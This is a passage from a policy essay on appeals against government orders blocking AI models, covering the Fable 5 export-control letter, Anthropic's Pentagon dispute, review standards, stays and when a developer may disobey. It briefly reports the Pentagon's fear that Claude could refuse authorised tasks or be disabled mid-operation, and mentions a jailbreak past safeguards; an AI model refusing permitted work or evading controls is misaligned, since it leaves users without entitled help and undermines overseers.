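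How much these objections matter depends on how quickly courts rule. Suppose developers challenge 10 orders and win 6 of the cases. If they obey in the meantime and each case takes three weeks, the public loses 18 weeks' use of those 6 models in total. If each case takes a year, the public loses six years' use. If the developers ignore all 10 orders instead, 4 models that the agency lawfully blocked stay on sale until the courts rule. Some of the other 6 may be dangerous too, because an agency can break the law in blocking a model that should be blocked.

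A rule that developers must obey first is therefore much easier to defend when a court can rule on the order, or at least suspend it, within weeks. The rule also needs exceptions like those the Supreme Court hinted at in the Birmingham case, so that an official can't create a duty just by issuing a baseless demand in official form.

### Was the Commerce letter within the department's powers?

The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military-intelligence users, allows is-informed letters.

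Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers, and critics argue that using a hosted model is neither. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and only an answer crosses the border. The regulations also treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's source code, architecture or weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

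BIS's earlier advice supports the critics. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the provider didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter arrived. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics take this as a sign that the department didn't already have the power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

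The letter also applied to every foreign national, while the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a company in Singapore. This might justify checks on foreign customers in general, but it less clearly justifies cutting off Canadian programmers whose employer Anthropic could identify.

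The government could also argue that access lets a foreign rival copy the model through distillation, which involves asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to copying ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If this laborious copying doesn't turn access into a release, it is unclear why distillation should.

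The government's best reply is that some of the model's answers could themselves be exports. Rozenshtein observes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some of what a model writes. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the user would undeniably have received them. The old advisory opinions would also matter less, because the cloud software they dealt with did not write new technical instructions for its users. If Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, the department could defend a complete ban as the only effective precaution.

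This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. His letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The case for the precaution also depends on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed. The department had a stronger case for restricting the foreign employees who could handle the weights, since giving them that access looks much more like releasing technology. Part of the letter may therefore have been valid even if the department had no power over ordinary customers.

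### The other objections to the letter

In claiming that the jailbreak was minor, Anthropic argued that the government had reached the wrong conclusion, which could not have excused disobedience. The claim also reflects a disagreement about when the government should control a model. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes controls on models that give an adversary something new from controls on any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic argued for the first approach when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. Hoefer thinks critics underestimate the second, because a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act too late to contain it. Judges would probably leave that choice to officials, particularly because Congress exempted export controls from the general statute on judicial review of agencies.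 Courts are more likely to hear a claim that the department lacked the power altogether.

The procedural objection is stronger against the department's reliance on Section 4817 than against its use of the military-intelligence regulation. In a June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in Section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that licences do, S&P Global reported. That answers the objection for the military-intelligence regulation, but it doesn't explain how the department could also rely on Section 4817 if it had skipped that section's steps.

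Some evidence suggests an improper motive, but it is weak. Just Security noted that the department had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. But the Pentagon's quarrel with the company doesn't show why Lutnick signed the letter, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit a launch. A court would want evidence of what Lutnick and his advisers considered, and the government has published none.

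If using a hosted model isn't an export, Anthropic needed no licence and could have ignored the letter and kept its customers online without committing an offence. Its position was stronger than that of Poulos, since nobody disputed that the ordinance covered his services. But testing the argument this way would have meant risking prosecution, and individuals who wilfully break the export-control law face up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would take that risk for a few weeks' sales, even with a strong legal case.

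### What no court has decided

Legion LegalTech, an American company with programmers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported, and that no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes this part of the complaint). The department withdrew the order a week later. At that point no court had decided:

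- whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export or a release of technology;
- whether a model, or what it writes, counts as technology under the regulations;
- whether Section 4817 allows the department to restrict a model by private letter, without public notice;
- whether a risk of military-intelligence use in some countries can justify a ban on foreigners from all of them;
- whether a developer that ignored such a letter could raise these points in its defence.

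The withdrawal made a ruling less likely, because American courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in effect. They can continue hearing a case if the government voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct and could easily resume it. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, which gave Legion a reason to ask for a ruling anyway.

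## What a fair appeal requires

If Larkfield has to obey an order until someone sets it aside, it matters a lot whether anyone can do so in time. To appeal a block on its new model, Larkfield needs to know why the licensing agency imposed it and what evidence the agency relied on. Someone other than the official who made the decision should hear the appeal and decide it soon enough for the result to matter. The rules must also specify how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer overturns it, whether the model stays offline during the appeal, and what Larkfield gets if it wins.

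An appeal that falls short on any of these can be useless even if it otherwise looks fair. An impartial judge can't help Larkfield much if she rules after its customers have moved to a competitor's next model, or if she can only tell the agency to explain its decision better.

### Reasons and evidence

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can go wrong when an agency decides before it hears from the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept the company out of defence contracts but did not stop it from releasing models. The designation was based on a four-page memo, and the main concern in it was that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only after it sued. It then explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending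 the claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had raised their concerns with it beforehand.

Reasons also help a developer decide whether to appeal. If the agency tells Larkfield only that its model is an unacceptable risk, Larkfield has to guess what to contest. Larkfield can rerun the test, repair the classifier or accept that the agency was right if it learns that the classifier missed 3 in 1,000 requests for attack code.

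Some of the evidence may be secret. Under the case law that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied, a government must normally give an organisation notice before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and accept at least a written reply. It can skip these steps if it shows a particular need for urgency, for example because a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but then the company cannot point out a mistake like the one in the memo.

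Britain reduces this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that party afterwards, so in a dispute about an AI model they would need help from a cleared engineer. Some developers could supply one. Anthropic's facilities have held a Top Secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, so it is harder for officials to claim they can't show the company anything. A start-up without clearances would depend on the advocate.

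How much an agency needs to withhold depends on the evidence. It could tell Larkfield exactly how a tester got past the safeguards, so that Larkfield can fix them. But it could give only a summary of the intelligence that foreign hackers wanted the model, because the agency may lose the source if it reveals how an intelligence service learned this.

### A reviewer who understands the model

An official who reconsiders her own decision has a reputation to protect. In the Pentagon case, the official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic, although the department's regulations assigned that job to its under secretary for intelligence. Judges are more independent, but few could tell whether a jailbreak test was sound.

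Drug regulators offer a more technical appeal. A company that disagrees with one of the FDA's review divisions can take the dispute to the next official up, and eventually to the head of the centre that reviews drugs. The appeal must rest on evidence the division already had, because new data goes back to the original reviewers. The agency aims to answer 90% of appeals within 30 days. In 2014 it turned down an appeal over flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, but told the company what further studies it wanted. It approved the drug the following year.

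At the European Medicines Agency, a company can ask for a re-examination of a negative opinion, and the agency's expert committee then appoints new lead reviewers. In July 2024 the committee advised against approving lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can make the brain swell. In November it recommended the drug for patients with at most one copy of a gene that raises the risk of swelling. In the main trial, about 8.9% of those patients had swelling, compared with 12.6% of all patients who took the drug. Donanemab, a similar drug, went from refusal to restricted approval in 2025. In October 2024 the committee re-examined masitinib, a treatment for motor neurone disease, and rejected it again.

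These examples show that an appeal can produce a better decision than a simple yes or no, though they don't show how often appeals succeed. The committee kept lecanemab from the patients at greatest risk and let others have it. A technical panel could likewise keep Larkfield's model from the general public but let hospitals and banks use it, much as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in late June.

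Neither agency's procedure is fully independent. The FDA's reviewers work for the agency whose decision they review, and the European committee votes on its own earlier opinion. A panel for AI appeals could draw its members from outside the agency, though many qualified people would have worked for Larkfield or its competitors. Larkfield would still need a court, because engineers have no special skill in deciding what powers Congress gave the agency.

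### How wrong a decision has to be

A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer overturns it. Of the 100 models in the worked example above, the regulator blocked 11.7 safe ones and 2.7 dangerous ones that the developer would have released. If the developer appeals every time, a searching reviewer, who redoes the assessment, might unblock 80% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones. A deferential reviewer, who checks only whether the regulator reasoned sensibly, might unblock 20% of the safe models and 1% of the dangerous ones.

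| Reviewer | Safe models freed | Dangerous models freed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 9.4 | 0.27 |
| Deferential | 2.3 | 0.03 |

With these invented figures, searching review is better unless a dangerous release does more than about 29 times the harm of withholding a safe model. Letting the developer override the regulator stopped being worthwhile when that ratio passed about 4.3. An outside reviewer who gets most cases right, even one who defers to nobody, is therefore much safer than a developer who overrules the regulator.

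American courts normally defer to an agency's factual and policy judgements. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, they set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. Larkfield would have a good case if the statute told the agency to weigh a model's benefits and the agency never mentioned them, but probably not if the agency weighed them and gave them less importance than Larkfield would.

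Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanent waste storage would release no radiation. The commission had admitted that this assumption was uncertain, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". An estimate of whether a new model will help attackers fits this description well.

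Courts give this deference on the assumption that the agency has done the scientific work. A judge can hardly defer to a prediction that the agency won't show her, and the government has never published its technical case against Fable 5. The Pentagon's memo also failed the arbitrary-and-capricious test, partly because an official wrote it one business day after Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The court thought the timing and the government's shifting explanations showed that the stated reasons were a pretext.

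Judges can still disagree about how much fear an agency may act on. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different statute. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a company that can't tamper with a model after delivery may still build refusals into it beforehand. But the California judge had also considered future versions of Claude, and thought the Pentagon's own testing before each installation dealt with that danger.

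On questions of law, judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. For forty years they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still find the agency's view informative, and Congress can still give an agency discretion. Suppose a statute requires a licence for every "new model" and Larkfield only changes the safeguards on an old one. A court would decide for itself whether the result is a new model, but it would still largely trust the agency on whether the change made the model more dangerous. If the statute let the agency define "new model", the agency would decide most of the first question too.

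### What export law takes away

Most of this system didn't apply to the Fable 5 order. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice, hearings and judicial review. Anthropic therefore couldn't have asked a court to cancel the letter just because the department had ignored evidence or explained itself badly.

A company can still argue that an export control violates the Constitution or falls entirely outside the statute, but the second argument is very hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour, because the company hadn't shown a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Under that standard, the argument that using a hosted model isn't an export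 might lose even if most judges thought it the better reading. *Loper Bright* may not help, because it interpreted the judicial-review provisions that export law excludes.

To claim a constitutional right to a hearing, Anthropic would have to show that the letter took away something the Constitution protects, as the Pentagon's designation did by damaging the company's reputation and barring it from contracts. The government would answer that foreign spies could have used the models during the hearing. That is a stronger argument for urgency than the Pentagon had, but a judge might ask why officials could not have warned the company confidentially a few days earlier.

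Part 756 of the export regulations provides an internal appeal. Anyone directly and adversely affected by an administrative action of BIS has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau. The appeal process probably covers is-informed letters, but it excludes challenges to the regulations themselves. The under secretary must give written reasons and decide within "a reasonable time", with no fixed limit, and can consult documents the company has never seen. The decision is final, and the action stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.

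Jeffrey Kessler would have reviewed Anthropic's appeal. His superior, Lutnick, had signed the order, and Kessler later defended it before Congress. Kessler might have been fair, but a company has little reason to expect fairness when a cabinet secretary's subordinate reviews the secretary's decision. Anthropic negotiated instead, which a small company without its money and contacts might not be able to do.

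### Keeping a model online during the appeal

A developer that can't wait for a final ruling can ask a court for a stay, which suspends the order, or for an injunction against enforcing it. American judges apply much the same test to both. They consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, how much a pause would hurt the other side, and whether a pause would serve the public interest.

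Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon show how much discretion this leaves. In March 2026 the California judge suspended the measures within 17 days of the lawsuit. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), without deciding who was likely to win. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it had no way to recover lost revenue from the government. But they did not want to make the military keep using an unwanted supplier during a conflict, and they gave that more weight than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

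Larkfield could argue that its case is different. Letting the public use a model doesn't force the armed forces to depend on it, and the hospitals that lose access are part of the public whose interest the court must consider. The agency would reply that a dangerous model can hurt far more people than a cancelled contract. In the worked example, about 19% of the disputed blocks concerned dangerous models. Suspending every disputed block would do more good than harm only if the harm from a dangerous model during the appeal was less than about 4.3 times the loss from withholding a safe one. If judges could pick out cases in which the chance of danger was only 5%, that limit would rise to 19 times. This is a good reason for courts to look at the merits before deciding on a stay, which the appeals court chose not to do.

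A court could choose an option between full release and none, such as letting vetted customers keep using the model while requiring Larkfield to log their requests. That wouldn't work for a model whose files anyone can download.

A developer can also lose a request for emergency relief by waiting too long to make it, as xAI did in Minnesota. The state had banned tools that turn photographs of identifiable people into realistic nude images, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech. It asked for emergency relief three days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August 2026, nearly three months after the governor had signed it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge took the wait as a sign that the harm wasn't urgent. On 4 September he refused an injunction without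 discussing whether xAI was likely to win.

On 2 October a federal appeals court granted xAI an injunction that suspends Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" while the company appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). Minnesota had told the court that the law was needed against a flood of child sexual abuse material, while xAI said it already had "rigorous protections" and denied that it had delayed (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*). Minnesota can't tell from the order whether the judges doubted the law itself or only thought xAI had more to lose. Regulators deserve reasons as much as developers do, particularly if a legislature has to decide whether to rewrite a statute.

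### An appeal slower than the market

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models led its index of general capability for a median of about seven weeks. Court cases usually take much longer. The table compares seven weeks with the length of recent proceedings. The dates for the Pentagon appeal come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

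| Proceeding | Days | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit to preliminary injunction, Anthropic in California | 17 | 35% |
| Request for a stay to refusal, Anthropic in Washington | 28 | 57% |
| FDA's target for answering an appeal | 30 | 61% |
| Request for an injunction to relief on appeal, xAI | 65 | 133% |
| Refusal to positive opinion, lecanemab | 111 | 227% |
| Lawsuit to final judgment, Anthropic in California | 171 | 349% |
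| Petition to decision, Anthropic in Washington | 200 | 408% |

The Washington appeal took 200 days even though the court had agreed to speed it up, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. If Larkfield's model was the best in the world on 1 March and its appeal took that long, Larkfield would win in mid-September, by which time roughly four later models might have held the lead. Fable 5's 18 days offline would have taken up more than a third of a typical lead.

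A model can keep earning money after seven weeks, though. Half of the leading models held the lead longer than that, most models never lead, and many customers will pay for the second best. The public also loses less than the developer does, because people can use a rival's model that is nearly as good. A regulator could fairly say that avoiding a catastrophe justifies the loss of a few weeks. But it should then admit that its first decision about a leading model is usually the only one that matters, and take more care with that decision.

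A faster timetable is possible if the dispute is narrow. The agency could give Larkfield its reasons and evidence with the order, Larkfield could reply within five days, and a judge could rule on limited access by day 10. A technical panel could then decide by day 28, leaving three weeks of a typical lead. Courts would still hear legal objections afterwards. The panel would have to focus on the disputed tests, since four weeks isn't enough to reassess the whole model, and the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that rushed reviewers make more mistakes. Holding the argument before launch would also help, because the model has no customers to lose yet.

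### What the developer gets if it wins

A developer can win its appeal and still be barred from deploying its model. An American court that finds an agency's order unlawful may cancel it or send it back for the agency to correct while leaving it in force. The choice depends on how serious the errors were and how much disruption cancelling the order would cause.

In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had denied Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a fair chance to contest its designation as a Chinese military company. The court left the designation in place because it had found only procedural errors. The California judge said Anthropic's case was different because the Pentagon had also violated the law's substantive requirements, and she cancelled the measures. So if Larkfield proved only that the agency had hidden the test results, it might win the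 right to see them while its model stayed offline.

The agency can also argue that its mistake made no difference. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepts this argument only if the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. A strict rule makes sense because an agency that never heard the developer's answer can't easily know whether it would have changed the decision.

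Even winning an appeal outright doesn't fully protect a developer. An agency that loses because it explained its order poorly can often issue the same order again with better reasons, and the developer usually can't recover the sales it lost while the original order was in force.

### When blocking a model restricts speech

Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing scheme needs much stronger safeguards than export law provides.

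In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider separately whether courts would protect each part of a model as speech. Training algorithms are text that engineers write and discuss, so courts would probably protect them to some degree. Courts probably wouldn't protect a model's weights, which instruct a machine and communicate nothing a person could read. They would probably protect what a model writes as the speech of the person using it, and consider the public's right to receive it, but not treat the model itself as a speaker. Mark and Scher take most seriously the objection that a language model's function can't be separated from its expression. An engineer can redesign a skyscraper's lifts without changing its façade, but a language model's function is to produce language.

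The separation still seems workable for some decisions. An agency is mostly regulating what a model does if it blocks the model for breaking into computers unaided, but it is regulating speech if it blocks one for writing persuasive propaganda. Explanations of how to exploit a flaw fall in between, and much of the argument over Fable 5 concerned such material.

The main precedent on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide quickly.

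If *Freedman* applied in full, the agency, rather than Larkfield, would have to start the case within a short fixed time, and it would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. A safety-case system instead makes the developer prove that its model is safe. Congress couldn't then impose that burden of proof for whatever part of a model counted as speech.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department's export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for internal appeals and allowed no judicial review of a refusal. The court later withdrew the decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the decision never became binding.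 The department's appeal rules, in Part 756, still set no firm deadline, so a developer could make the same complaint about delay today.

A well-designed AI law could avoid the full *Freedman* requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that they didn't apply to a permit system for large events in parks, because the city didn't consider what anyone would say there. Such a system needs only clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court. A licence based on how well a model can attack computers is closer to the park permit than to film censorship, though a developer would argue that the words the model writes are what make it dangerous. Minnesota's law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it depends on what an image shows, but it punishes companies after the fact and requires no licence.

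Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval regulation for AI even if the First Amendment covers models, because its procedures would protect developers. That depends on what Congress writes. A statute with published standards, a deadline and a prompt court hearing would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. None of these protections is visible in the unpublished White House framework, although the government can say that a voluntary scheme restrains nobody.

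### Appeals in the European Union

European regulators must follow more steps before issuing an order. The AI Act applies rules from the EU's law on product inspections, under which officials must state their exact grounds and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. They may act first in an urgent case but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

If the Commission tells Larkfield to withdraw its model, Larkfield can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or used its powers for an improper purpose. The Commission might argue that the court can't annul the decision because Article 93 lets it make only a "request", which isn't binding. This argument would probably fail, because the Act allows a fine for ignoring the request.

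On complex technical questions, the court looks for a manifest error and doesn't substitute its own assessment for the Commission's. But it does check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes everything the Commission needed to consider. A report based on last year's version of the model would fail this check. The court would usually accept a cautious reading of sound tests.

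Since an annulment action doesn't suspend the order, Larkfield would have to ask the court's president for interim relief, with a plausible case and proof of serious, irreparable harm. Financial loss generally doesn't count unless it threatens the company's survival, so a rich developer would find interim relief very hard to get. The appeals court in Washington was less strict and treated unrecoverable revenue as irreparable harm.

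Fines receive the most thorough review. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over them and can cancel, reduce or increase the amount on its own judgement. Judges can reconsider the full amount of a €600 million fine, but they would review a withdrawal only for errors, even if it cost Larkfield far more in lost sales.

European appeals can also take years. In July 2018 the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a cancer drug made by the Spanish company PharmaMar. The General Court annulled the refusal in October 2020 over doubts about the impartiality of an expert who had advised on it. In June 2023, almost five years after the refusal, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

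For high-risk systems, the Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies but doesn't specify who should hear the appeal. In practice a company usually complains to the notified body first, and international standards for certifiers bar anyone involved in the original decision from handling the complaint. A company that is refused a certificate could also apply to another body, but it would have to declare the refusal.

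### Customers and people at risk

Developers may have good reasons not to appeal. Anthropic was negotiating for the return of its models when Legion, the American legal software company, sued over the order in June. The same day, according to Business Standard, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for its efforts to resolve the matter quickly. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may prefer not to fight them in court, so customers can be the only ones willing to test whether an order is lawful.

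Legion had a stronger claim to be heard than a member of the public who wanted to try Fable. Its complaint relied on a contractual right to use the model, as MLex reported, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" because Legion would permanently lose ground to competitors. That argument would be hard to prove, since its rivals had lost Fable too and other strong models remained available. But losing a tool it had paid for and built into its product is the sort of concrete injury American courts require.

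No judge ruled on any of it. Legion voluntarily dropped the suit about two weeks after filing it, once the department had lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). If Legion had continued, the government would probably have asked the court to dismiss the suit because the order was no longer in force. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) records that the government did this in a long-running case over computer files for 3-D-printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating their export. An agency can therefore impose a control, withdraw it before a hearing and leave its power untested for the next company. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, had sued partly because he feared a similar order later, perhaps against OpenAI.

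People who fear an approval have much less access to the courts. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a group of doctors challenged FDA decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they could not sue, because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and couldn't show that the decisions would injure them. A hospital worried about Larkfield's model would face the same difficulty, since it can't say in advance whether criminals will use the model or whom they will attack. It could show an injury after an attack, but an appeal would then come too late to prevent that injury.

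If only developers can appeal, reviewers will correct decisions that are too strict but never see those that are too lax. In the worked example, the regulator wrongly approved one dangerous model, and no developer had reason to appeal the approval. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court would also learn to approve doubtful models.

The AI Act goes a little further than American law by letting companies that build on a general-purpose model complain that its provider has broken the rules. A licensing statute could give the same right to hospitals, security researchers and evaluators such as METR. Competitors would be tempted to use it to delay each other's launches. To discourage this, the agency could accept only complaints with new evidence about safety, answer them within a few weeks, and leave the model on sale in the meantime unless the evidence pointed to an immediate danger.

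## When a developer may refuse

A developer that loses its appeal, or can't get one in time, still has to decide whether to comply. Philosophers have argued for decades about when people may break the law for reasons of conscience. They mostly had protesters and soldiers in mind, but the conditions they proposed can be applied to companies. These conditions are much easier to meet when a developer declines to do something than when it releases a model that a regulator has forbidden.

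### Five ways to respond

Suppose a licensing agency forbids Larkfield to offer its new model to the public, and Larkfield is sure the model is safe. Larkfield can comply under protest, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A company can also protest by obeying too literally. *Uncivil Obedience*, a law review article, describes people who disrupt a legal system by following its rules in an exaggerated or unexpected way. If the agency asked for a report on every change to the model's safeguards, Larkfield could send 400 trivial reports a day. That would break no rule, but it would waste the time of officials who should be looking for real dangers.

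Larkfield can also close its business in the country and launch elsewhere. Companies are generally free to do this, but threatening to leave can become a way to overrule the regulator. *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026) models such threats mathematically, prompted by a 2024 conflict between Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court. In the model, firms win political concessions by threatening to withdraw infrastructure investment from governments that depend on it. As a result, some governments tolerate harmful activities, which erodes their democratic institutions, and they then tolerate even more. By this reasoning, a government would worry much more about Larkfield leaving if the country's hospitals ran on Larkfield's models than if they could switch to a competitor.

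The next two responses break the law openly. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an excerpt from the philosopher's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines conscientious refusal as not complying with a more or less direct legal order. The authorities know about the refusal, but the person refusing isn't trying to win over the public. A pacifist who won't join the army is an example. The excerpt defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy by appealing to the majority's sense of justice. If a government ordered Larkfield to remove the safeguard that stops its model from helping to design viruses, and Larkfield said no, that would be conscientious refusal. If Larkfield released its forbidden model on a date announced in advance and called on Congress to change the licensing law, it would be attempting civil disobedience.

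Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from a test case, in which someone breaks a rule to get a court's ruling on it. People who bring a test case will stop if they lose, while civil disobedients are prepared to go on opposing the law. A developer that thinks an agency exceeded its powers usually wants a test case. Disobeying an order is a dangerous way to get one, because the American rule requires people to obey orders until a court sets them aside.

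The last response is concealed evasion. Larkfield might sell the forbidden model under the name of an approved one. Rawls accepts that conscientious people sometimes act in secret, and gives the example of those who broke the fugitive slave laws, who needed secrecy to protect people escaping slavery. A developer that hides a release mostly protects itself, and it keeps regulators and potential victims from watching for the harm.

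### The conditions for breaking the law

Rawls thought that in a nearly just democratic society, civil disobedience should normally target a substantial and clear injustice and come only after ordinary political appeals, made in good faith, had failed. If many groups had equally good reasons to disobey, they might also have to hold back, because serious disorder could follow if they all acted. He added that a full account would have to allow for injury to innocent third parties.

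Most disputes about AI risk don't involve a clear enough injustice to justify refusal. Rawls thought economic policies were usually poor targets for civil disobedience because judging them requires theory, statistics and "plain hunch", which makes it hard to keep out self-interest and even harder to convince others of one's good faith. Estimating how much a model helps attackers raises the same problems. Larkfield would have a much better case for refusing if the agency had blocked its model for criticising the president.

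Some philosophers reject this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports Robert Goodin's objection that the line between injustice and bad policy is arbitrary, and that people may disobey over international and climate policy. Even if Goodin is right, Rawls's worry about self-interest remains, and it applies more to a company with a product to sell than to climate protesters.

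Rawls doesn't require dissenters to exhaust every legal option before civil disobedience, since they could always send another petition, but they need good reason to think more appeals would be fruitless. Losing money during a slow appeal doesn't show that the appeal is hopeless, though a developer whose model may lead the market for only seven weeks will be tempted to treat it that way. Conscientious refusal is different, because Rawls thinks a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for a higher authority to review it. Larkfield could likewise refuse at once to remove the safeguard against designing viruses.

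With AI, it matters a great deal that others may disobey too. If Larkfield's confidence entitles it to ignore the agency, every equally confident developer is entitled to do the same, and the most overconfident one may release a very harmful system. Rawls advises dissenters to assume that their own case is no stronger than other people's, because an injured group is tempted to overrate its claims.

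Kimberley Brownlee is less strict about openness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that people may act secretly if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about US surveillance. She still expects people to show their sincerity by taking risks. Her *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023), which concerns nonviolent climate activism, describes conscientious protesters as willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions.

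When the only likely harm is a blocked gate at a military base, protesters may need only to take responsibility afterwards, because warning the police beforehand would end the protest. Releasing a dangerous model also requires warning hospitals beforehand so that they can protect themselves. If Larkfield can succeed only by surprising them, it shouldn't go ahead.

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which can be covert, evasive or even violent, and thinks each kind needs its own justification. She also argues that fairness and the duty to support justice, which philosophers often use to defend obedience, can require people to resist injustice. But she still expects those who resist to respect other people's basic interests, such as life and bodily safety. Her work would therefore offer little support to a company that secretly released a dangerous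 model, even though she allows secrecy.

For Rawls, accepting the legal consequences shows that a lawbreaker still respects the legal system. Delmas thinks this means submitting to arrest and prosecution, but not pleading guilty or giving up a defence. Larkfield could therefore fight a fine in court and still accept the consequences, but it would be evading them if it moved its money abroad so that the agency had nothing to collect.

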